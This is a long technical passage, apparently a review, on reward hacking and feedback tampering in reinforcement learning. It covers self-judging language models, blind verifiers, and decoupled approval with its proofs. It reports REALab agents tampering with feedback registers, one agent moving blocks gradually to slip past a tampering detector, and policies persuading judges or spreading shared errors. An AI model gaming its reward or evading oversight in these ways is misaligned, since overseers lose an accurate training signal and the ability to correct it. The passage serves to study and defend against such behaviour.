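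The bad result with the simple instruction shows how strongly the policy's answer had influenced the judge. A judge that solved each problem independently would accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. This judge got 93% of the problems right when working alone, so it should have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong answers.

In the strictest version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the policy gets a reward only if the two final answers match. On the full test set, this blind verifier accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones. When Zhou used it to train the Qwen policy, the verifier accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs.

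For the Gemma policy, the verifier was Qwen3-4B, which accepted about 0.5% of the wrong answers, a single ambiguous question in each test. This run changed both the judge's model family and what the judge could see, but results from the hacked runs show that the improvement came from having the judge solve the problems without seeing the answers, not from changing the family. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from those runs when it saw them, but 0.5% and 1.0% when it solved the same problems blind.

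The remedy keeps the reward accurate, but the policies did not get better at mathematics in these short runs. The conditions were also favourable, because the verifier had room to reason and solved 93% of the problems, while the policy had to answer without written reasoning and got about a quarter right. A copy judging work at the limit of its own ability would not have this advantage. In the programming test, where Zhou picked the program the judge rated highest out of 16, committing to a solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which usually got the problems wrong.

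A blind verifier closes the persuasion path, since nothing the policy writes can affect the verifier's solution. A wrong answer can still earn a reward if the verifier makes the same mistake, so a verifier that is right on 93% of the questions can reward wrong answers on at most 7% of them. If the verifier is a current copy of the policy, the parameter path is also open, because an update that leads the policy to a new mistake may lead the verifier to the same one, and the wrong answer will then be rewarded.

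Matching final answers is impossible when a question has no single checkable answer. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) developed a partly blind method for such cases in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*. Suppose one answer takes the words "Nice job" as praise and another takes them as sarcasm. A frozen copy of the starting model reads both answers and proposes tests that would favour one over the other, such as whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The frozen copy then checks each test against the recording or text, which it can do without the policy's answer. An answer's score is the share of supporting tests that hold minus the share of opposing tests that hold, and only the answer with the highest score earns a reward.

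Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B this way and tested it on four sets of questions about people's feelings, intentions, humour and preferences. Scores rose on all four, from 63.1 to 69.5 for humour and from 44.7 to 75.4 for preferences. With direct self-judging, the humour score fell to 60.4 and the preferences score rose to 46.7. The methods differ in how the judge works, so the gain is not evidence for freezing in particular. The policy also keeps some influence over its training signal, because the tests compare only the answers it gives.

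### The case for refreshing the judge

A frozen judge's scores stop guiding the policy once the policy has learned every difference the judge can detect. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tried to remove this limit by training the judge alongside the policy. A model called the Challenger writes tasks that the policy, called the Solver, finds hard, and the Solver learns to answer them. The Judge is a separate reward model from a different family, so it is not a copy of either. In each of ten rounds, the Judge stays fixed while the other two train, then trains in turn.

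Training the Judge on its own verdicts could reinforce its biases, so Chu and colleagues use pairs of answers whose order they assume in advance. In half of the pairs, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering. In the other half, an answer assembled from solved subtasks counts as better than the Solver's direct answer, an idea taken from iterated amplification. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ to a task x, training reduces

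−log σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻))

where J is the Judge's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, the Judge in effect gives it an 88% chance of being better.

The 4-billion-parameter policies trained with the frozen Judge did about as well as those trained with the refreshed one for three rounds, but then stopped improving. Refreshing the Judge raised final scores by 1.7 points on tasks with checkable answers (54.4 against 52.7) and by 4.4 points on open-ended ones (20.8 against 16.4). The gain on checkable tasks is more reliable evidence, since other language models graded the open-ended tasks and may favor the same kinds of answers as the Judge. With a smaller Judge of 3 billion parameters, the gains from refreshing were only 0.6 and 2.8 points.

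The Judge also improved. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent benchmark for reward models, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. The largest gain, from 85.1% to 89.9%, was on pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. This suggests the Judge became less swayed by elaborate style. However, the answers in RM-Bench are fixed and did not come from a model trained to fool this Judge.

The assumed labels are also far from perfect. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model, compare the answers in each pair. It preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, though more than half the time from the fourth round on. A less visible risk is that if the Solver picks up a persuasive but bad habit, the pairs that favour its answers will train the Judge to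 prefer answers that show it, much as the overseer in the toy model came to approve of whatever its copies did often. This is the inheritance path, running through the Judge's training data even though the Judge shares no weights with the Solver.

Robots offer a better source of labels, because anyone can see whether a robot completed its task. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a reward model to estimate from camera images how likely a robot arm is to succeed. The reward model learned from 50 attempts by the starting policy, which then trained on the reward model's estimates. The improved policy made 50 more attempts, and both the reward model and the policy trained again. In the fixed version, the reward model trained once on all 100 attempts before the policy trained on its estimates.

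The version with the refitted reward model had a success rate 8 to 12 percentage points higher than the fixed version on two tasks, picking a carrot off a moving conveyor and stacking one shuttlecock on another. With 50 trials per task, that is only four to six more successes, or roughly one standard error for each task. Both reward models had learned from the same attempts, so the advantage did not come from extra data. It may have come from refitting the reward model or from training the policy in two stages, but the comparison does not separate the two.

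A fixed reward model can stay accurate after the policy it grades is retrained. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), a fixed model judged whether a robot's task was moving forwards or backwards with 85.2% accuracy on attempts from before reinforcement learning and 85.5% on attempts from afterwards. The retrained policy mostly visited more of the successful states that the model could already assess. Updating the reward model helps most when the policy reaches behaviour that the old model cannot assess.

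### What freezing the judge changes

The results for and against refreshing are compatible because the refreshed models learned from different sources. In Zhou's loop, the judge learned only from its own verdicts, which could not reveal a mistake that had persuaded it. The robots' reward model learned from real outcomes, and J-Zero's Judge learned from labels that did not depend on its own scores.

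| Judge | Parameter path | Persuasion path | Errors shared with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current copy | Open | Open | Many, and new ones can spread at once |
| Frozen copy | Closed until a refresh | Open | Many of those present at the start |
| Frozen model from another family | Closed | Open | Probably fewer |
| Frozen copy that solves blind | Closed until a refresh | Closed | Remain, but wrong answers can earn a reward only where the copy makes the same mistake |
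| Separate judge refreshed on real outcomes | Closed | Open between refreshes | Fewer where outcomes reveal them |

Freezing the copy that acts as judge keeps it from changing along with the policy, but the policy can then learn what persuades that fixed judge. Using a different model as the judge makes some mistakes less likely to pass, and having the judge solve the problem without seeing the policy's answer removes the benefit of persuasive writing. It is less clear how much using a current copy as the judge adds to the danger. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same policy against current, refreshed and frozen copies of itself and check the answers against a hidden answer key.

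## Decoupled approval: the algorithm and its proof

Freezing the judge leaves open the channel path, in which the policy changes the score after the judge has given it. Even a judge that no answer can persuade gives no protection against this. In an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah gives the example of a personal assistant whose software writes the user's satisfaction ratings to a file and trains on that file. The assistant could earn a perfect score by rewriting the file.

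Decoupled approval weakens the link between what the agent does and what training reinforces. The agent executes one action and asks the overseer about a separately drawn one. Training reinforces only the second. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give two versions of the method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* and prove that neither rewards tampering, provided that tampering changes all scores in the same way.

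### From approval-directed agents to decoupled feedback

In 2014 Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which estimate how highly their overseer would rate each available action after thinking it over, and take the action with the highest estimate. The rating covers everything the overseer expects to follow from the action, so the agent doesn't have to pursue a distant goal of its own. But the agent's choices depend on the overseer's understanding, so in chess it would play the move the overseer thinks best, even if another move wins.

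*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) explains the appeal of the idea by comparing two agents. One values a plan by the rating a person will give it once it is complete, so a plan to brainwash the rater would score highly. The other uses the rating that the person would give the plan now, and someone who has not been brainwashed would rate that plan badly. The essay also points out that no person could rate every plan, since a capable AI might weigh billions or trillions of them, many in terms that people cannot read. A learned substitute would have to do the rating, and its ratings could differ from the person's.

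The other source of decoupled approval is a theory of false rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents for which the observed reward of a state can differ from its true reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper proves that no learning method can cope with such errors in general, because without some assumption about the errors, every method's worst-case loss of true reward is at least half that of the worst possible method. Without such an assumption, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

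Ordinary reinforcement learning makes matters worse, because the robot learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence against the reading it receives in the shower. In what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning, an agent can learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how much reward it should get for standing in the shower.

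Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one gives false readings. If the readings in both states give the first a value of 0 and the second a value of 1, these values must be correct, since otherwise both states would be giving false readings. An ordinary learner gets a reading of each state's value only in that state, so seeing 0 in the first and 1 in the second rules out only one of the four possible combinations. More generally, if at most q states give false readings, a majority vote among more than 2q states always recovers the true reward.

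In this theory, feedback concerns a randomly chosen state, which may be unlike any the agent will meet. Uesato and colleagues instead ask about the agent's current state, as Christiano had proposed, and about an action it might take there. Their method doesn't need to identify false readings. Kumar and colleagues also describe the method as closely related to counterfactual oracles, which are question-answering systems that learn only from answers nobody has acted on.

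### Corrupt feedback decision processes

The proofs use a formal model that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) present in *REALab*. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward function and a discount factor. A corrupt feedback decision process adds a set of queries, a set of possible feedback and a corruption function c. Each step has four parts:

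1. In state s, the agent chooses an action a to execute and a query k to submit.
2. The overseer answers the query with the true feedback δ(s, k).
3. The executed action leads to a new state s′.
4. The agent receives the recorded feedback, c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).

The agent never sees the true feedback directly. Because the corruption depends on s′, the executed action can influence it.

This model separates two purposes that rewards normally serve together. The true reward function measures how well the agent performs the task, and the agent cannot alter it. The feedback function δ supplies the information for training, and the agent's designer can choose it freely. It might return a demonstration, a rating or a comment on a hypothetical action.

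For a personal assistant, the state includes the user's mood and sources of information. The true reward reflects the preferences the user would have without manipulation, and the corruption function covers every difference between those preferences and what the user reports. An assistant that gets its user hooked on games, so that the user becomes easier to please, therefore corrupts its feedback just as much as one that edits a file.

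In decoupled approval, each query k is an action, and the feedback δ(s, k) is a number that is higher for actions the overseer would rather see in state s. Approval already takes later effects into account, so the learner maximises the approval of its next action, with a discount factor of zero. *MONA* (2025) later used the same combination of short-sighted learning and far-sighted approval against multi-step reward hacking.

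Uesato and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the overseer knows the environment well enough that the action it approves of most in each state is also the best one in the long run. If the overseer most approves of a worse action, the agent learns to take that action.

Their second assumption is that corruption is additive and query-independent, which means that it has the form

c(s′, k, d) = d + o(s′)

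where d is the true feedback and o(s′) is an offset that depends only on the new state. A button that adds 10 points to the next score, whatever the question was, fits this description. The executed action determines whether the agent presses the button, but the query makes no difference to the offset. An action that raised only the scores for queries about itself would violate the assumption.

### Why ordinary approval training rewards tampering

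Ordinary approval training asks about the action that the agent has just executed, so k and a are the same. The recorded approval is then δ(s, a) + o(s′), and the learner comes to prefer the action with the highest value of

δ(s, a) + E[o(s′) | s, a]

where E stands for the average. The second term rewards any action that tends to raise the offset. Training can therefore favour tampering even when the overseer judges every action correctly.

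Tampering can get higher expected approval than honest behavior even if it rarely succeeds. Suppose it raises the probability of an offset L in the observed approval by D, compared with the best honest action. Its expected observed approval is then higher if D × L is greater than the honest action's lead in true approval. With an offset of 10 and a lead of 1, D only has to be greater than 0.1.

With a discount factor of zero, the learner no longer gains by working towards a later opportunity to tamper, the way the Q-learning agent with a permanently fixed reward did. It still gains from any opportunity it can exploit with a single action.

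One way to close the gap is for a person to score each action the agent proposes before the agent takes it. The score is then on record before the action can affect it. Uesato and colleagues use this arrangement to explain the idea behind their method, but they consider it impractical because the agent would have to wait for a person at every step.

Christiano suggested an arrangement that needs less human input in *Human in the counterfactual loop*. Before each decision, the system has a small chance, such as 0.001%, of consulting a person. Otherwise it relies on a prediction of what the person would have said. An agent that made ten decisions a second would consult the person about once every three hours. The person could also reply long after the decision, which saves time but creates a new opportunity for tampering, because by then the action may have affected the person or the record.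 Decoupled approval also allows late replies, but it deals with tampering by making the executed action independent of the action being scored.

### The policy-gradient version

The simpler of the two algorithms modifies the policy gradient. Starting from some initial weights θ, it repeats these steps:

1. Observe the current state s.
2. Draw an action a from the policy's probabilities in s. In a separate draw from the same probabilities, choose a query k.
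3. Execute a, which leads to a new state s′, and ask the overseer about k.
4. Receive the recorded approval d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).
5. Update the weights by θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s).

Here α is the step size and π(k | s) is the probability that the policy gives to k. Moving the weights in the direction of the score function, ∇ log π(k | s), makes k more likely. A high recorded approval therefore makes the query more likely in future. The executed action affects the update only through its effect on d̃.

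Only the second step differs from ordinary approval training, which would set k equal to a. The two draws must be independent, but k can still happen to equal a without harm. Requiring them to differ would create a new bias. Suppose two actions have true approvals of 1 and 0, and executing the better one adds 10 to every score. The agent would then ask about the worse action only after executing the better one, so it would record 10 for the worse action and at most 1 for the better one.

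The proof that the algorithm doesn't reward tampering takes only a few lines. In a given state, the average update, leaving out the step size, is

E[(δ(s, k) + o(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[o(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The first term on the right is the update that ordinary approval training would make if nobody could tamper with the feedback. The second term contains all the corruption. It splits into a product because the offset depends on the executed action, and the algorithm draws the query independently of that action. This step would fail in ordinary training because the offset would be large exactly when the query was about tampering.

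The last factor, the average of the score function, is always zero:

Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible queries. The first equality holds because the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π. The rest follows because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so any increase in the probability of some actions is matched by an equal total decrease in others. Adding the same offset to every score therefore leaves the average update unchanged. Programmers rely on the same fact when they subtract a typical score from every reward to reduce noise in ordinary policy-gradient training.

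The average update is exactly the one the learner would have made with uncorrupted feedback. This holds for every state, policy and size of offset.

### A two-action example

Uesato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-action process. The overseer gives the good action an approval of 1 and tampering a 0, but executing the tampering action adds 10 to the recorded score. Ordinary approval training records 1 for the good action and 10 for tampering, so the agent learns to tamper.

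Now suppose that a decoupled learner tampers half the time, and that its only weight is the log-odds of tampering. The score function is then 0.5 for a query about tampering and −0.5 for a query about the good action. Four cases are equally likely:

| Executed action | Query | Recorded approval | Push on the log-odds of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | −0.5 |
| Good | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
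| Tampering | Good | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | +5 |

Queries about the good action average 6, and queries about tampering average 5. The order is right again, because the tampering raises both averages equally. The average push is −0.25, the same as without corruption. Ordinary training uses only the first and last rows, which give an average push of +2.25.

The good action's average stays 1 point higher however often the policy tampers. When the policy tampers 90% of the time, the averages are 10 and 9. When it tampers 1% of the time, they are 1.1 and 0.1. As the policy learns to avoid tampering, the offset that tampering adds to both averages gradually disappears.

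The same arithmetic suggests that the additive form is stricter than the policy-gradient version needs. Suppose that tampering replaces every score with 10 instead of adding 10, as the assistant might do by filling its file with perfect ratings. If the agent tampers 50% of the time, the recorded scores average 5.5 for the good action and 5 for tampering. The good action's lead has halved, but it still scores higher. If the agent always tampered, every recorded score would be 10 and it would learn nothing. This kind of corruption can therefore slow or stop learning, but it doesn't steer the policy towards tampering.

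Decoupling removes the bias from the updates but leaves a lot of noise. In the table, individual pushes range from −5.5 to +5, with a standard deviation of about 3.7 around their average of −0.25. With honest feedback the standard deviation would be 0.25, so while the learner tampers this often, it would need about 220 times as many samples to estimate the direction of the update equally well.

The overseer in the example gives tampering a score of 0 because it does nothing useful. The overseer doesn't need to recognise it as tampering, and Rohin Shah considers this a fairly weak requirement. When the assistant proposes to rewrite the ratings file, the user only has to notice that this wouldn't help with the assistant's work. Decoupling adds no penalty of its own, however, so if the overseer mistakenly gave both actions a score of 1, the average update would favour neither.

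Judging actions the agent doesn't take can also be harder than judging those it does, since the overseer has to imagine the results. Uesato and colleagues mention that amplification could help. If the overseer's helpers were current copies of the policy, the parameter path would be open again, because each update would also change the approval function δ. The result about single updates would still hold for the current δ, but the results about where learning ends up assume that δ stays fixed.

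### What the proof says about learning over time

Uesato and colleagues distinguish between the direction of a single update and the policy that training eventually reaches. A method has aligned update incentives if applying its average update to the weights does not lower the expected approval in any state. It has aligned convergence incentives if the policy converges to one that always chooses an action with the highest approval.

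The proof of the first property covers a policy that mixes two fixed strategies and learns only how much to use each. If R₁ and R₂ are the expected approvals of the two strategies, the average update to the mixing weight is R₁ − R₂ multiplied by a positive number. The average update therefore always shifts the mixture towards the strategy the overseer prefers. Individual updates can still go the wrong way, as the last row of the table shows.

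For policies in general, the average update is the same as in ordinary policy-gradient learning with uncorrupted feedback, so decoupled approval has the same guarantees and weaknesses. Under standard conditions, the gradient shrinks to zero. The policy reaches the best possible approval if expected approval is a concave function of the weights, which rules out lower peaks where training could get stuck. Neural networks rarely satisfy this condition, so a network could settle on a mediocre policy, as it could even with uncorrupted feedback.

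### The Q-learning version

The second algorithm keeps a table with a value Q(s, k) for every action k in every state s. With a discount factor of zero, the target for each value is the recorded approval, with no estimate of the next state's value. The learner therefore doesn't bootstrap or need a target network.

At each step, the learner makes two independent draws, one for the action to execute and one for the query. Each draw usually picks the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally picks at random. Random picks become rarer as the learner returns to a state more often, though for queries their probability never falls below a fixed minimum. After executing a and receiving the recorded approval d̃ for k, the learner updates only the entry for the query:

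Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) Q(s, k) + α d̃, where α = α₀ / (M(s) × P(k))

Here α₀ is a small constant, M(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, and P(k) is the learner's probability of drawing k as its query.

Dividing by P(k) is an importance-sampling correction, which compensates for the learner querying its highest-valued action far more often than the others. Suppose α₀ is 0.05 and the learner is on its tenth visit to a state with two actions, where it queries the highest-valued action with a probability of 95%. The step size is about 0.0053 for that action and 0.1 for the other. Multiplying each step size by the probability of its query gives 0.005 in both cases, so the two values move at the same rate on average. Without this correction, the algorithm can end up favouring tampering, even in the two-action example.

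With the correction, the average change in each Q-value at the next update is

(α₀ / M(s)) × (δ(s, k) + E[o(s′)] − Q(s, k))

The average offset is the same for every k because the query is drawn independently of the executed action. Suppose both Q-values in the two-action example are 5 and the average offset is also 5. On the tenth visit, the value of the good action rises by 0.005 on average, while the value of tampering stays the same. More generally, if the overseer prefers one action to another, either the table already ranks the preferred action higher or the next update raises its value relative to the other's on average.

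Uesato and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, for any two actions k and k′ in a state s, Q(s, k) − Q(s, k′) converges to δ(s, k) − δ(s, k′) with probability 1. In the example, the good action's lead in the table converges to 1. The Q-values therefore end up ranking the actions as the overseer would, and the highest Q-value belongs to an action that the overseer approves of most.

The proof follows the error in this difference from one update to the next. The offset enters each update multiplied by the difference between the two actions' step sizes. An action that is not the query has a step size of zero. The correction makes the two step sizes equal on average, so the offset contributes only noise, and each update multiplies the expected error by 1 − α₀/M(s). Over many visits, the average step sizes α₀, α₀/2, α₀/3 and so on add up to infinity, so they can remove any initial error.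 Their squares have a finite sum, so the noise dies out. The minimum probability of random queries is needed here too, because it prevents the correction from producing very large steps.

The convergence result covers states the agent keeps visiting, and it requires a separate table entry for each action in each state. It does not extend to neural networks, which compute their Q-values from shared weights.

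## Decoupled approval under test, and where it fails

In 2020 Uesato and colleagues also tested decoupled approval with neural networks in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering.

### A world with movable feedback

In most simulators, the reward reaches the learning algorithm through a part of the program that the agent's actions can't affect. REALab instead keeps all feedback in registers, which are physical objects in the same space as the agent. The standard register has a base block and an offset block, and its value is the distance between them along one axis. To record a score, the feedback program places the offset block at the corresponding distance from the base block's original position. The agent then reads the distance between the two blocks.

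If the agent pushes the offset block, only one reading changes, because the program repositions that block for the next score. Pushing the base block shifts every later reading in the episode, because the program keeps measuring from that block's old position.

In the Unlock Door task, the agent moves around a large room and collects small apples worth 1 point each. If it stands on a sensor, a door opens to a second room with a large apple worth 10 points. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

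Uesato and colleagues used a neural network as the overseer. They first trained an agent on true rewards that it could not corrupt, then used its Q-values to compute approval. An action's approval was its Q-value minus the average Q-value of all available actions. This signal contained no penalty for moving registers. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

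### Tampering rates and returns

The return in this table is the average true reward per episode.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
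| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with incorruptible feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the registers and ignored the apples. Even the agent with incorruptible feedback, which had nothing to gain from tampering, disturbed the registers in 6% of episodes. The decoupled policy-gradient agent did so at the same rate, so its remaining tampering was probably accidental.

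Decoupling cut tampering by two thirds with policy gradients and by about half with Q-learning. But most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from an earlier change: giving the Q-learning agent approval instead of rewards and setting its discount factor to zero, which cut tampering from 78% to 26%. This agent collected apples as intended until its route happened to take it close to a register, and then it picked up or threw the blocks. The experiment changed the feedback and the discount factor together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

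The agent with the detector shows why penalising tampering can fail. The detector was a network trained on examples of tampering. When tested on a standard agent's episodes that were not in its training data, it caught every case of tampering. A new agent, trained with a penalty for detected tampering, learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Decoupling doesn't depend on recognising tampering, so Uesato and colleagues suggest combining it with the penalty.

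The evidence is limited to a few training runs, and no person took part as overseer. Each result averages two runs, or three for standard reinforcement learning, where the tampering rate varied by 20 percentage points. For the other agents it varied by less than 3 points, well below the differences between ordinary and decoupled approval. Returns varied by less than 1 point, so the gain from 13.4 to 13.7 could be noise, but the gain from 9.5 to 11.9 is probably real.

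Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and four actions each, in which the corruption depended only on the state reached. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of the overseer's return. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded on all 1,000 problems, while ordinary approval succeeded on 35%.

A second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, gave no evidence that decoupling helps. The agent had to collect some objects and avoid others, and this time the researchers trained the overseer network to penalise tampering. Agents trained with ordinary approval tampered in only 1% of episodes with either algorithm, compared with 1% and 3% for decoupled approval. Without that penalty, the overseer network often tampered when it acted in the world, and so did agents trained on its approval. Decoupling keeps corrupted scores from steering the policy, but the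 agent still learns whatever the overseer approves of, which can include actions that disturb the registers.

### When the policy is a common cause

In the Unlock Door task, decoupled Q-learning tampered more often without its importance-sampling correction, which gives larger updates to actions the learner rarely queries. The query and the executed action are drawn independently at each step, but they are correlated over a whole training run because both come from the same changing policy.

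In the two-action example, the overseer gives the good action a 1 and tampering a 0, and executed tampering adds 10 to any score. Suppose the policy tampers 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% in the second half.

| Period | Average score when asked about the good action | Average score when asked about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 10 | 9 |
| Second half | 2 | 1 |
| Both halves pooled | 2.8 | 8.2 |

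The good action scores 1 higher than tampering in each half, but tampering scores 5.4 higher in the pooled data. This happens because most queries about tampering come from the first half, when the policy tampers often and all scores are high. The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Without the correction, a Q-learner has the same problem, since each Q-value is a running average of past scores. Suppose it executes and queries its highest-valued action 95% of the time. While tampering has the highest value, that value settles near 9.5, and the value of the good action climbs slowly towards 10.5. Once the good action has the higher value, the learner mostly stops tampering, and queries about the good action return only about 1.5 on average. The learner queries the good action often, so its value drops quickly. The value of tampering stays near 9.5 because the learner rarely queries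 it, so tampering soon has the highest value again.

With the correction, both values fall at the same average rate after the switch, and the good action stays ahead. Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times on this example from random starting values. They counted the runs in which the good action had the higher Q-value more than 80% of the time:

| Method | Runs that favoured the good action |
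|---|---|
| Decoupled, with the correction | 98% |
| Decoupled, without the correction | 15% |
| Ordinary approval | 0% |

The uncorrected version often succeeded when the good action started slightly ahead, because the learner then seldom tampered. So decoupling helps somewhat even without the correction, but the result depends on where the learner starts.

The policy-gradient version needs no separate correction, because the derivative of log π(k | s) already divides by the probability of the query. It favoured the good action in 95% of runs. In the failed runs, the learner started with such a strong preference for tampering that it hardly explored.

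The correction may work less well with neural networks. In the Unlock Door task, it reduced tampering from 19% to 12%, which was still twice the rate of the agent with incorruptible feedback. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the network's shared weights might weaken the correction, while Rohin Shah thinks the remaining difference could be noise.

The same problem could affect other systems that pool feedback from several versions of a policy. Suppose a developer logs approvals over many months and trains a reward model on the whole log. With the numbers above, the reward model would score tampering at 8.2 and the good action at 2.8, even though the system drew every query independently. Weighting each record by the inverse of its query's probability when it was drawn would restore the right order, with averages of 6 for the good action and 5 for tampering.

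### Tampering that favours itself

The proofs assume that tampering shifts the scores of all queries equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings and describe an exception called self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the scores specifically of queries about those same actions. For example, an assistant might show its user an article praising video games. The user might then give a higher score to the idea of showing such articles, but not to the idea of tidying a spreadsheet.

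Suppose that in the two-action example, executed tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering. The good action always scores 1. A query about tampering scores 10 if the agent also happens to execute tampering at that step, and 0 otherwise. If the policy tampers with probability p, queries about tampering therefore average 10p. The average push on the log-odds of tampering is

p(1 − p)(10p − 1)

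which is negative only if p is below 0.1.

| Probability of tampering | Average score for tampering | Average push on its log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | −0.009 |
| 5% | 0.5 | −0.024 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | +0.16 |
| 50% | 5 | +1.0 |

Training makes tampering rarer below 10% and more common above it. In general, the threshold is the good action's lead in true approval divided by the size of the offset. An offset of 100 would lower the threshold to 1%.

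Decoupling still helps, because ordinary approval training would record a 10 every time the agent tampered and would favour tampering at any p. Uesato and colleagues suspect it can be proved that decoupled updates point in the right direction with high probability if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at each step, but they leave the proof to future work.

A policy can also cross the threshold by chance. At p = 5%, the query and the executed action are both tampering about once in 400 steps, and the recorded 10 then pushes the log-odds up by 9.5 times the step size. With a step size of 0.1, this raises the probability of tampering from 5% to about 12%, above the threshold. With a step size of 0.01, it rises only to about 5.5%, and the ordinary updates can gradually bring it back down.

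The threshold applies to a group of actions together if they raise one another's scores. Suppose a policy has ten ways of tampering, each with a probability of 2%. If executing one adds 10 only to its own score, each scores 0.2 on average and training discourages them all. If executing any one adds 10 to the scores of all ten, each scores 2 on average and training favours them. This matters for language models because they are often very unlikely to produce exactly the same answer twice, but many different answers can share a style that the overseer has come to prefer.

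REALab can't fully test this kind of corruption. Kumar and colleagues note that its two-block registers can shift all later feedback by a constant or change the feedback at one step, but can't permanently raise the scores of particular actions. Agents in REALab can also solve the tasks without noticing the registers. When the registers were too far from the apples, agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. An assistant that talks to its overseer as part of its job would much more easily come across ways to influence the scores. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat failure in REALab as a serious warning, but success as only weak evidence that a method is safe.

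### An overseer that contains copies of the policy

If copies of the policy help the overseer, they can bias its scores in a way that decoupling doesn't remove. Suppose a cautious answer deserves 1 point more than a confident one. If the copies' advice adds 3 points to every score, the extra points cancel in the average update. If it adds 3 points only to confident answers, confident answers score 2 points higher than cautious ones, and training reinforces them.

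This bias depends on the query, and it is already in the overseer's judgement when the overseer gives the score. It makes no difference which answer the policy executes, so drawing the two answers independently doesn't help. If b(s, k) is the bias in the score for query k, the average update contains the extra term

E[b(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)]

which is zero if b is the same for every query but generally not otherwise.

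Decoupling would therefore not have helped in the earlier toy model of a bad habit, where approval of style T depended on the overseer's copies and not on the executed answer.

Feedback errors that depend on the content of an answer are easy to produce. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) set up a language model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". A reward model trained on preferences between that model's answers then favoured the version with the word in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs. Their overseer contained no copies of the policy, so the experiment doesn't show how large b would be in a system where the overseer does.

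### What decoupling costs

Under decoupled approval, the overseer must judge actions that the agent may never take, which is especially hard for small motor commands. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking about larger actions, such as which location to go to. But a large action can set off a long series of smaller ones, some of which might tamper with the feedback. Short-sighted learning doesn't protect against tampering that happens entirely within a single action, so decoupling becomes more important with larger actions.

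The method also needs a lot of feedback. The approval agents in REALab trained for about 100 million steps. A person giving one judgement per second for 40 hours a week would need more than 13 years to give that many. Uesato and colleagues didn't try to reduce the amount of feedback, but they mention other approval-based methods that trained agents to play an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels with less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Those results suggest that people could train agents by approval, but decoupling adds noise while the agent still tampers, so it would require more judgements.

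The scores must also be accurate. In REALab they came from a network trained on the true rewards, and no human overseer could match its accuracy. *MONA*, which doesn't use decoupling but also relies on an overseer's approval, shows what can happen when approval is less reliable. In one of its experiments, an agent in a small grid world had to push a block into a hole watched by a camera, and could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two blocks. The researchers started with perfect approval and added random errors. With larger errors, the agent was less consistent at doing the task as intended, and training had to use a longer time horizon for it to do well. But a longer horizon also made cheating more likely.

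The network in REALab rated each action as if the agent would act perfectly afterwards, so a score that was accurate on that assumption could still be wrong for an agent that makes mistakes. A shortcut along a cliff might deserve a high score for a perfect driver but a low one for a learner that often swerves. Uesato and colleagues note that approval would ideally account for the mistakes the current policy is likely to make, but people may find such judgements unnatural. Updating the scores as the policy changes would also give the policy a new influence on its own training signal.

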